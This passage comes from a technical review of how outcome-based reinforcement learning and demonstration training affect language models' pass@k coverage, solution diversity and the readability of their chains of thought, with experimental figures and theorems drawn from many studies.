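At $k=256$ and $p=0$ this is 256. At $p=1/8$ it is about $4\times10^{-13}$, because a model that succeeds one time in eight is already practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256.

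This is awkward for GRPO, which with eight rollouts learns only from problems the model has just solved at least once, and those have almost nothing left to gain at k = 256. One success in eight is a noisy estimate of $p$. For example, a problem with $p=0.005$ produces at least one success in eight about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Yuan and colleagues average over this uncertainty and still find that a problem with one success has about 3% as much to gain as a problem with none.

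Between the fifth and last passes of their 20-pass training run, pass@1 on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The total combines gains and losses. Across three tests, the base model failed 265 problems on all 256 attempts. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of these at least once. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

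Some of these changes are luck, since a problem with a tiny chance of success can go from zero correct attempts to one without any learning. Suppose a problem goes from 0 correct attempts out of 256 to $c$ out of 256. If its true success rate hasn't changed, the $c$ successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 512 attempts, and the chance that all of them fall in the second half is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

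That is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more correct attempts, but 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least that many before training. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for gains. Counting earlier checkpoints slightly strengthens the case for new abilities, because 11 of the 265 problems reached five correct attempts at some point during training.

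Yuan and colleagues also tried training only on problems the model had solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Training only on those it never solved raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder tests, while training on problems it solved more often tended to lower it. When all eight attempts fail, the model can learn only which attempts to avoid. Making those less likely makes others more likely, including some correct ones. Many of these problems were still within the model's reach. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts will fail all of its first eight 87% of the time.

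### Useful variety or lucky guesses?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly find it in 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that spreads its wrong answers widely is still more likely to hit the right one by chance over many attempts, and outcome training reduces that spread. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of final answers over 32 attempts, which is zero when all the answers agree. It fell from 1.30 to 0.66 under ProRL, while average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens increased, so it varied its wording more while giving fewer different answers.

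Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, to see how much guessing mattered. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the successes, but the base model's advantage on these very hard AIME problems is only one problem.

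Guessing is harder to rule out in some of the larger counts. In Wu and colleagues' data, 26 of the 107 non-mathematical problems that ProRL's first version lost came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Each model had 2,048 attempts, and a model that names enough people or dates will sometimes name the right one. Losing that ability is hardly a loss of reasoning. Wu and colleagues also point out that with so many attempts, even a checker's rare mistakes can affect the result.

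Programming gives cleaner evidence than short-answer questions because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. On one release of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ProRL's first version solved 10 problems that its base model did not, but failed 21 that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues also found that base models overtake outcome-trained models on code when given enough attempts. Pass@k therefore seems to measure mostly real solutions for k up to a few hundred, especially on code, while scores after thousands of attempts at short-answer questions include an unknown amount of guessing.

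The practical value of this coverage depends on whether someone can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer with good tests can run 100 candidate programs and keep one that works. Someone who asks a mathematics question only once benefits from outcome training because it improves pass@1.

### When accuracy itself collapses

In the experiments so far, single-attempt accuracy kept rising or leveled off. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied runs in which it rose and then abruptly dropped. This happened in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, including two that penalized moving away from the starting model. They attribute the drop to the loss of strategies. They count two attempts as the same strategy if training on either one changes the probabilities of other attempts in a similar way. On a sample of mathematics problems, grouping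 attempts this way roughly matched the distinctions a person would draw between methods.

Their explanation combines two theorems. According to the first, as long as a model's accuracy stays between 0 and 1, training will very probably concentrate almost all of its probability for a problem on a single strategy. According to the second, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to sustain its accuracy:

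$$|\mathcal{S}|\;\ge\;C\,m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of usable strategies across a test of $N$ problems, $P$ is the accuracy, $m$ is the smallest number of strategies the model started with on any problem, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The term $\gamma$ is the share of problems on which at least one attempt gives an answer that belongs to a different problem. Huang and colleagues argue that training eventually pushes the number of strategies below $m$, at which point accuracy must fall.

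The first theorem's conditions on learning rate and response length are realistic, since they hold comfortably with a learning rate of one in a million and responses of 3,000 tokens. The conflict between the two theorems is less convincing. A model that always used one sound method per problem would score 100%, as the indifference theorem implies, so concentration alone cannot lower accuracy.

The formula allows this too. With 500 problems, four initial strategies for each, $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the minimum is about 310 strategies at 70% accuracy and about 580 at 80%. A model with one strategy per problem has 500, which is enough at 70% but not at 80%. Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on a constant that the theorem doesn't give.

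The second theorem also requires that different problems mostly have different answers. GPQA, a science test with four options per question, doesn't meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues note that concentration need not cause a crash there. Their results agree with this, but the comparison isn't a strong test of the theory because GPQA differs from the mathematics tests in many other ways.

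Their measurements are more persuasive than the proof. They tracked an index of how similar the training signals from a group of attempts are. The index is 1 when the attempts are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. In the runs that crashed, it passed a warning threshold early in training and rose sharply around the crash. Concentration therefore preceded the crash, although something else could have caused both. Not all long runs crash. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on held-out problems stayed level for 15 passes.

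### Repairs that need no worked solutions

The easiest fix is to stop training earlier. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a variant of outcome training that gives successes less weight than failures. On OlympiadBench, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the base model's 78.5%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

Their own method, Bayesian boundary gating, keeps training but concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. It works in three steps:

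1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the program counts the successes, $m$.
2. The program estimates how much the problem could still add to pass@k. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates on the eight results, and averages $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ over the success rates that remain plausible.
3. It multiplies the problem's training signal by that estimate, or skips the problem if the estimate is very small.

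With $k=16$, the setting used in the paper, a problem's weight is 6.0 with no successes, 2.1 with one, 0.7 with two and 0.2 with three. Problems with four or more successes drop out. The method also gives successes less weight than failures. It does not subtract GRPO's group average from its rewards of +1 and −1, so groups of eight failures still provide a training signal.

On MATH-500, a 500-problem test, gating reached 75.6% at pass@1 and 96.6% at pass@256, compared with 77.5% and 93.0% for GRPO. On OlympiadBench, gating matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5% and raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, though early stopping had already achieved most of that improvement. Gating had a clearer lead on AIME 2025, with a pass@256 of 63.3% against 53.3% for both the base model and early stopping, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems.

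Uniform-correct policy optimization, from Lochab and colleagues, changes how credit is divided among successful attempts at the same problem. It keeps GRPO's total advantage but gives more of it to attempts that the model considered unlikely. If $n$ attempts pass and $\hat q_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ relative to the other passing attempts, its share is

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

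The setting $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose three attempts at the cookie problem pass with the dozens method and one passes with the direct method. Suppose also that we treat each method as a single response, with a probability of 0.30 for the dozens method and 0.15 for the direct method. GRPO would give all four attempts an advantage of 1. With $\tau=0.5$, each dozens attempt gets 0.9 and the direct attempt gets 1.3. The dozens method still receives more in total, but the ratio falls from 3:1 to about 2:1.

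Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five tests:

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, uniform-correct | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, uniform-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

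Correct solutions to the same problem also shared fewer equations, with the average proportion unique to one solution rising from 18.2% to 21.5%. This is more direct evidence of variety than pass@k, although the same equation written differently can count as new. The paper compares the method with GRPO and other repairs, not with the starting models, so the results don't show whether it restores all the coverage that GRPO loses. For the second model, a simpler method that rewards uncertainty did almost as well, with a pass@64 of 83.1%.

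Reweighting can't help a method that never appears among the rollouts. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated how often a method recovers after becoming rare. Their artificial model had two equally rewarded groups of correct responses. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare that it appeared less than once per set of rollouts on average, and it recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those cases. All of these runs included a KL penalty.

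Their remedy is to save a varied selection of the starting model's own correct solutions before outcome training. If a saved solution later becomes less likely than it was initially, the method trains the model on it again, focusing on the tokens whose probability fell most. On six mathematics tests, this raised the average pass@8 of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 45.4% under GRPO to 46.9%, with almost no change in pass@1. The saved solutions are, in a sense, demonstrations written by the model itself.

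Huang and colleagues instead make sure several strategies appear in the first place. Before training, a stronger model suggests four methods for each problem, without calculations or answers. The model being trained makes a separate group of attempts using each one. A balancing term then compares how much more likely each strategy's correct solutions have become since the start, and converts these amounts into shares that add up to 1. If one strategy has a share of 0.55 and the other three have 0.15 each, the term pushes the first down and the others up until all four reach 0.25. The term doesn't oppose growth common to all the strategies. After training, the model proposes its own method for each new problem.

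With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe, and its accuracy didn't crash. It also scored 56.4% on LiveCodeBench, up from 52.2%. The suggestions alone didn't change GRPO's AIME 2026 score, so the balancing term seems to have been essential. But the four methods came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, so some of the variety came from outside the model being trained.

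## Do demonstrations keep more variety?

Yue and colleagues' pass@k curves show that outcome training can leave a model with less variety than its base model had, but not that demonstration training would have preserved more. In theory, demonstrations have the advantage, because the policy that minimizes their training loss is as varied as the demonstrations. But when Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured variety after each stage of training in three lines of Olmo 3 models, the largest drops came from demonstrations (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026).

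### Three lines of Olmo 3

The Think line learns to write long chains of thought by training on traces from two teacher models, while the Instruct line trains on a broader mix of sources to answer directly. Both then train on preference pairs and finish with reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models start outcome training directly from the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from arithmetic and programming to summaries and stories. They compared only the final responses, without the chains of thought. Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network turns each response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The score is the average distance between pairs of lists, so it is zero when all 16 responses mean the same thing. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's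 diversity.

| Line | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct figure for demonstrations is misleading on its own, because Olmo 3's Instruct line started from the Think line's demonstration-trained checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity. After training on a second, broader set of demonstrations, the model had 62%, so the second set seems to have restored some of the variety that the first had removed.

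Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep loss of variety to its two teachers and advise developers to use more. The Olmo 3 comparison can't confirm this explanation because it didn't vary the number of teachers while keeping everything else the same. The explanation is still plausible, and *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports a benefit from varied demonstrations that lasts through later outcome training.

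Reinforcement learning after demonstrations usually changed diversity little, with one large exception. On GSM8K, it cut the Instruct line's diversity score from 0.141 to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. Preference training had just raised the score from 0.105. Fewer mistakes can't explain much of the drop, since accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% and the score among correct answers alone fell from 0.137 to 0.074. A late stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left, so the small average losses at the end of the Think and Instruct lines are weak evidence of what outcome training would do to a more varied model.

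The answer also depends on the measure of variety. Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct phrases, and by that count the Think line became more varied. Its average score rose from 0.42 to 0.58, and its score on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The count also goes up when each text repeats itself less, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the 16 stories differed more from one another.

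They also tested whether writing a chain of thought itself narrowed the Think models' answers. Suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks. They conclude that it left diversity unchanged, so the loss of diversity must be in the weights. Their figures support this for most tasks, but on all three summarization tests, suppressing the reasoning roughly doubled the final Think model's diversity.

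### Fewer mistakes or fewer solutions?

When a model stops making mistakes, it loses the variety that its wrong answers added, which isn't worth keeping. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues labeled each response as correct or incorrect and measured diversity again among only the correct ones.

The result depends heavily on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model scored 0.411 for variety across all responses and the final Instruct model scored 0.093. Among correct programs, the score fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, so about nine-tenths of the loss came from removing programs that didn't work. On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, the score among correct responses fell from 0.333 to 0.155, nearly as much as the score for all responses. For mathematics, Karouzos and colleagues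 estimate that 57% to 64% of the loss was real narrowing, meaning less variety among correct answers.

The HumanEval figure is the least certain. The score requires at least two correct responses to a problem, and the base model solved few problems, so its average probably reflects the easier ones.

Even the base model's correct answers varied little. On GSM8K, they were equivalent to about 1.7 completely different responses, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the final Think and Instruct models on most of the tasks with checkable answers. The difference still affected majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers. Voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, but that model was already right 93% of the time.

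### What did the RL-Zero models learn?

The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety but also many of its weaknesses. On GSM8K, they solved 50% to 61% of problems on the first attempt, about the same as the base model.

The stories are an even clearer example. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each model's stories with the base model's. RL-Zero stories won 49% to 55% of the time, and an exact copy of the base model would win about half. None of the RL-Zero rewards concerned creative writing, so training was unlikely to change it much. The final Think and Instruct models won 97% of their comparisons, but their stories had only 37% of the base model's diversity. That makes them a better choice for someone who wants one good story, though they might not be for someone who wants 16 different ideas.

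A fairer test compares models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This suggests that the RL-Zero model's variety isn't just a by-product of mistakes, though the Think model wasn't trained to answer without reasoning.

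Results on HumanEval suggest the opposite. First-attempt success rose from 1.6% to 66.5% in a later RL-Zero version trained on code. Its correct programs differed in structure by 0.58 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the Instruct model and 0.53 for the Think model. So its advantage in variety was mostly gone on a test where outcome training had greatly improved it. On MBPP, another programming test, its programs remained more varied than the Instruct model's, at 0.90 against 0.69, but it solved only 25% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 38% for the Instruct model.

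### Counting methods

Semantic diversity is a poor guide to whether two solutions use different methods. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge pairs of correct mathematics solutions. Measures based on wording or meaning sometimes gave a higher distance to two versions of one method than to two different methods. Correct solutions to the same problem share much of their setup, which hides differences in method, and rewording can make solutions look different even when the method is the same.

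Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model group correct solutions by approach. Its judgments matched the human labels 85% of the time. GRPO reduced the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem by 22% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (from 2.30 to 1.79) and by 10% in a 7-billion-parameter one (from 1.96 to 1.76).

Another way to avoid the problem is to use tasks where a program can identify the solution. In graph coloring, for example, neighboring points must have different colors, and several colorings may be valid. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of such tasks and measured the probability that two correct responses give different solutions:

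$$\text{diversity}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is solution $c$'s share of the correct responses. For the cookie problem, the formula gives 0.47 before training. It would give zero if the model always used one method.

Outcome training lowered this measure in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, across three algorithms and five kinds of task. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 afterwards in the worst case. Large finished models can show even less variety. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid coloring in all 1,024 attempts at one set of graph problems, but eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colorings. This result covers only the finished model, so we can't tell from it which stage of training was responsible for the lack of variety.

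Neither study compares outcome training with demonstrations, but together they show that the 93% figure for RL-Zero doesn't carry over to solution methods in other models. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) does compare the two, and it examines the chains of thought that the Olmo 3 study left out. The researchers sampled 256 attempts at each competition mathematics problem and grouped attempts whose text overlapped heavily. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had more distinct groups of correct attempts than their base models, while outcome-trained models had fewer.

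The drop in variety after outcome training is more convincing than the increase after demonstrations. A more accurate model has more correct attempts to group, so the number of groups would normally rise with accuracy, but here it fell. The increase after demonstrations may partly reflect higher accuracy, and grouping by shared text can count a rewording as a new line of reasoning. Still, all the demonstrations came from one teacher, so learning from a single teacher doesn't always reduce the variety of reasoning.

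### Too many passes over the same examples

Longer training on demonstrations can also reduce variety. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained two small models for ten passes over 30,000 mathematics examples. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The team also sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Later checkpoints gave fewer different answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations, and most of the probability for each problem ended up on a single chain of reasoning.

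They explain the drop by how success is spread across problems. If $\rho$ is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then the average pass@2 over a test is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}2]=1-\Big[\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\rho]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big]$$

Of two models with the same pass@1, the one whose success rates vary more between problems has the lower pass@2. For larger k, a similar relationship gives an upper limit on pass@k. As training continued, success rates moved towards 0 and 1, which raised their variance.

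Dang and colleagues suspect overfitting. If each question comes with one solution, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that solution's tokens. The model can then become just as certain on new problems, including those it gets wrong. Averaging the weights of the last checkpoint with those from the end of the first pass through the training data recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned from 114,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, its pass@k grew more slowly instead of falling.

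Two later experiments also show that prolonged demonstration training can reduce variety. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), it barely changed pass@1 on MATH-500, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but reduced the gain from repeated attempts from 15.3 points to 11.2. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), more demonstration training raised a 3-billion-parameter coding model's pass@1 before GRPO but lowered the best pass@10 it reached during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%.

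These experiments show that training on demonstrations alone can reduce coverage, but they don't show that outcome training avoids the same problem. Dang and colleagues also prove a version of the winner-take-all result for outcome training without a KL penalty, in a simplified model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes their account because it found no consistent loss of pass@k in outcome-trained models. But it tested only up to k = 10, and in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base models caught up only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

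### Open-ended writing

Pass@k can't be used for requests that have no correct answer, such as "write a metaphor about time". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means the same meaning. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Many of the metaphors about time compared it to a river.

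Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river. But Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human responses, so nobody knows how much more varied a group of people would have been.

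Their study can't show which training stage is responsible, because it compares finished models, and many of the developers don't disclose how they trained them. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, compare training stages for a single model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They gave a separate base model ten responses to the same prompt, one after another. If the last response is still hard to predict from the other nine, the set counts as varied. The score also accounts for how plausible each response is, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety.

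| After which stage | AlpacaEval prompts | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Demonstrations | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| Preference pairs | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Outcome training | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Demonstrations account for 76% of the total drop in variety on the first set of prompts and 63% on the second. Outcome training accounts for 5% or less, but it came last, after most of the drop had already happened. In the RL-Zero models, outcome training came first, and their stories kept 97% to 101% of the base model's semantic diversity. However, the rewards used in that training had nothing to do with stories.

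## Does the model's reasoning stay readable?

A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't reward a model for writing a chain of thought that people can follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model trained with such a verifier and no demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but that its reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one response.

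The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Neither depended on how the reasoning was worded. Some of the new habits were easy to follow. For example, words that signal checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The model also mixed languages, probably because its base model had learned mainly from English and Chinese text.

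For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

An English chain of thought with 400 words, 20 of them Chinese, would earn 0.95. The formula doesn't measure whether the words make sense, so a random string of English words would earn the full 1.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from demonstrations. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as outcome training went on, despite the earlier demonstrations. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, while its accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek plots these results but gives no figure for the drop. R1 also learned from readable demonstrations, so its clearer reasoning can't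 be attributed to the language reward alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1 might still reason in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

### When English earns more reward

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) examines that third-language problem. The researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and used GRPO to train three small models that could already follow instructions. They then measured the share of words in each chain of thought that were in the question's language. The table shows some results on the translated GSM8K test.

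| Model | Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Korean | 6.6% | 46.5% | 14.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Ukrainian | 7.4% | 45.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 99.3% |

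Where the share collapsed, the models had switched to English. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. It differs from the loss of variety among equally good solutions, because reasoning in English earns more reward. Before training, OLMo 2 solved about 71% of the problems in English but fewer than 7% in Korean. A rollout that switched to English was therefore more likely to pass, and GRPO then made its English words more likely. The amount of text available in a language can't be the whole explanation, since Llama switched to English from Ukrainian but not from Thai, while Qwen did the opposite.

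Harder training problems can trigger the switch away from Korean. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen's words on the GSM8K test were Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training set, the share was 14.5%. Accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them.

Training Qwen on Korean demonstrations for the same mixture of problems kept 96.8% of its words in Korean, but its MATH-500 accuracy reached only 30.9%. Demonstrations specify the language of every token, so they preserved Korean reasoning even where English reasoning would have worked better.

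Keeping the language during outcome training also had a price. The researchers tried several methods on the Llama model that had switched from Ukrainian to English:

| Training method | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Discarding rollouts that are mostly English | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Less random sampling (temperature 0.8 instead of 1.0) | 65.6% | 81.2% |

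These losses of 5 to 8 percentage points are larger than the slight loss DeepSeek describes. One likely reason is that DeepSeek's model was already strong in the languages it had to use, whereas Llama had to give up its best language.

Larger models can switch languages too. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reached 83.3% on Chinese GSM8K with almost no Chinese in its reasoning, although an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning stayed above 90% Chinese. A solution in English may be useless to a Ukrainian student, but an English-speaking safety researcher can read it more easily than one in Ukrainian. Cross-lingual collapse therefore changes who can follow the reasoning without turning it into nonsense.

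### A mathematical definition of drift

Reasoning can also stay in English while its words and constructions move away from ordinary usage. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define this language drift as a distance from human writing:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_H(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_H(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for problem $x$. Nobody knows this distribution, so nobody can calculate a real model's drift, but some properties of the drift can be proved.

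The definition of drift covers a loss of variety as well as a loss of readability, because this form of KL divergence is large when a model rarely writes something that people do write. In the cookie problem, the model that used the dozens method 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people, has a drift of 0.35 from its choice of methods alone, even if it explains each step clearly.

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems, all of which assume that texts have a limited length and that people, demonstrations and ordinary models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

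The first theorem treats outcome training as any sequence of models, starting from a given one, whose expected reward never falls below that of the model before. The drift of the last model, $\pi_n$, then has no upper limit:

$$\sup\,\mathrm{LD}\big(\pi_n^{\text{outcome}}\big)=\infty$$

The proof uses a model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. It mixes $n$ parts of this model with one part of the starting model. The reward doesn't fall, but almost every response a person might write becomes $n+1$ times less likely, which adds about $\ln(n+1)$ to the drift. That is 4.6 for $n=99$ and 13.8 for $n=999{,}999$.

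This shows that unlimited drift is compatible with a rising reward, but it doesn't show that training causes such drift. GRPO reinforces responses that appear among the rollouts, and the least human-like response would almost never appear. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which would count heavily against such a response. Sullivan and Koller say that outcome training permits drift but doesn't necessarily cause it.

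The second theorem treats demonstration training as a sequence of models whose average loss on the demonstrations never rises. In this case there is a finite limit $\gamma$:

$$\sup\,\mathrm{LD}\big(\pi_n^{\text{demo}}\big)\le\gamma<\infty$$

The demonstrations are a fixed distance from human writing, and a model whose loss never rises can't end up further from the demonstrations than it began. But the resulting limit on drift from human writing can be enormous, because the formula for $\gamma$ includes the largest ratio between the probability that people would write a text and the probability that the demonstrations' source would. If people were twice as likely as a teacher model to choose each of 100 tokens, that ratio would be at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and a limit that large rules out very little. The limit also doesn't make the demonstrations readable, since a model that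 copied R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning would learn to mix languages. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular demonstration run could drift further than an outcome run.

### Does accuracy require drift?

The third theorem has the most serious implications, because it connects drift to performance. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be all the models with a drift of at most $\epsilon$, and let $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ be a model's expected reward. For every limit $\epsilon\ge 0$, there is a looser limit $\delta>\epsilon$ that allows a higher reward:

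$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{B}(\delta)}\mathcal{R}(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)}\mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

A perfect model never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite. Blending a little of the perfect model into the best model within some drift limit produces a model that earns more reward, so the blend must lie outside the limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers who want the most capable models will have to accept more and more drift.

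That conclusion is too strong, because a model can satisfy the theorem by changing only its answers. Suppose people answer a problem correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write. A model that writes the same reasoning but answers correctly 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14. At 99.9%, its drift is 0.37, about the same as the drift from favoring the dozens method in the cookie example. The theorem guarantees that a looser limit allows some gain in reward, but not a gain of any particular size.

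Sullivan and Koller reply that changing the answers is still a kind of drift. They argue that if a model wrote human-like reasoning but gave correct answers to problems people usually get wrong, its words would have changed their meaning. But a model could instead learn to write the correct reasoning that a minority of people write. If 10% of people solve a problem, a model that solves it 99% of the time using only their solutions has a drift of 3.8, and every word of its reasoning could come from a person. So the theorem doesn't show that better reasoning has to become harder to read. Sullivan and Koller have not tested the theorem experimentally, though they see DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with it.

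### Can other models follow the reasoning?

They tested whether outcome training makes reasoning less readable than demonstration training does. They trained three small base models on GSM8K with each method, using five random seeds for each pairing, for a total of 30 runs. The outcome runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

To measure readability, the researchers cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small, instruction-tuned models then guessed the answer given by the model that wrote it. They didn't see the problem, so they had to rely on the reasoning. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. A second test instead used models trained with the same method from the other four seeds to make the guesses.

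The readability columns below give the area between the two methods' curves. A negative number means that readers followed the outcome-trained models less well.

| Base model | Accuracy, outcomes | Accuracy, demonstrations | Outside readers | Outside readers, matched accuracy | Readers from other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
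| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

Outcome training made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than demonstration training did, but it made almost no difference for Qwen. The pattern held for checkpoints with similar accuracy, so the lower accuracy of the outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models doesn't explain the gap.

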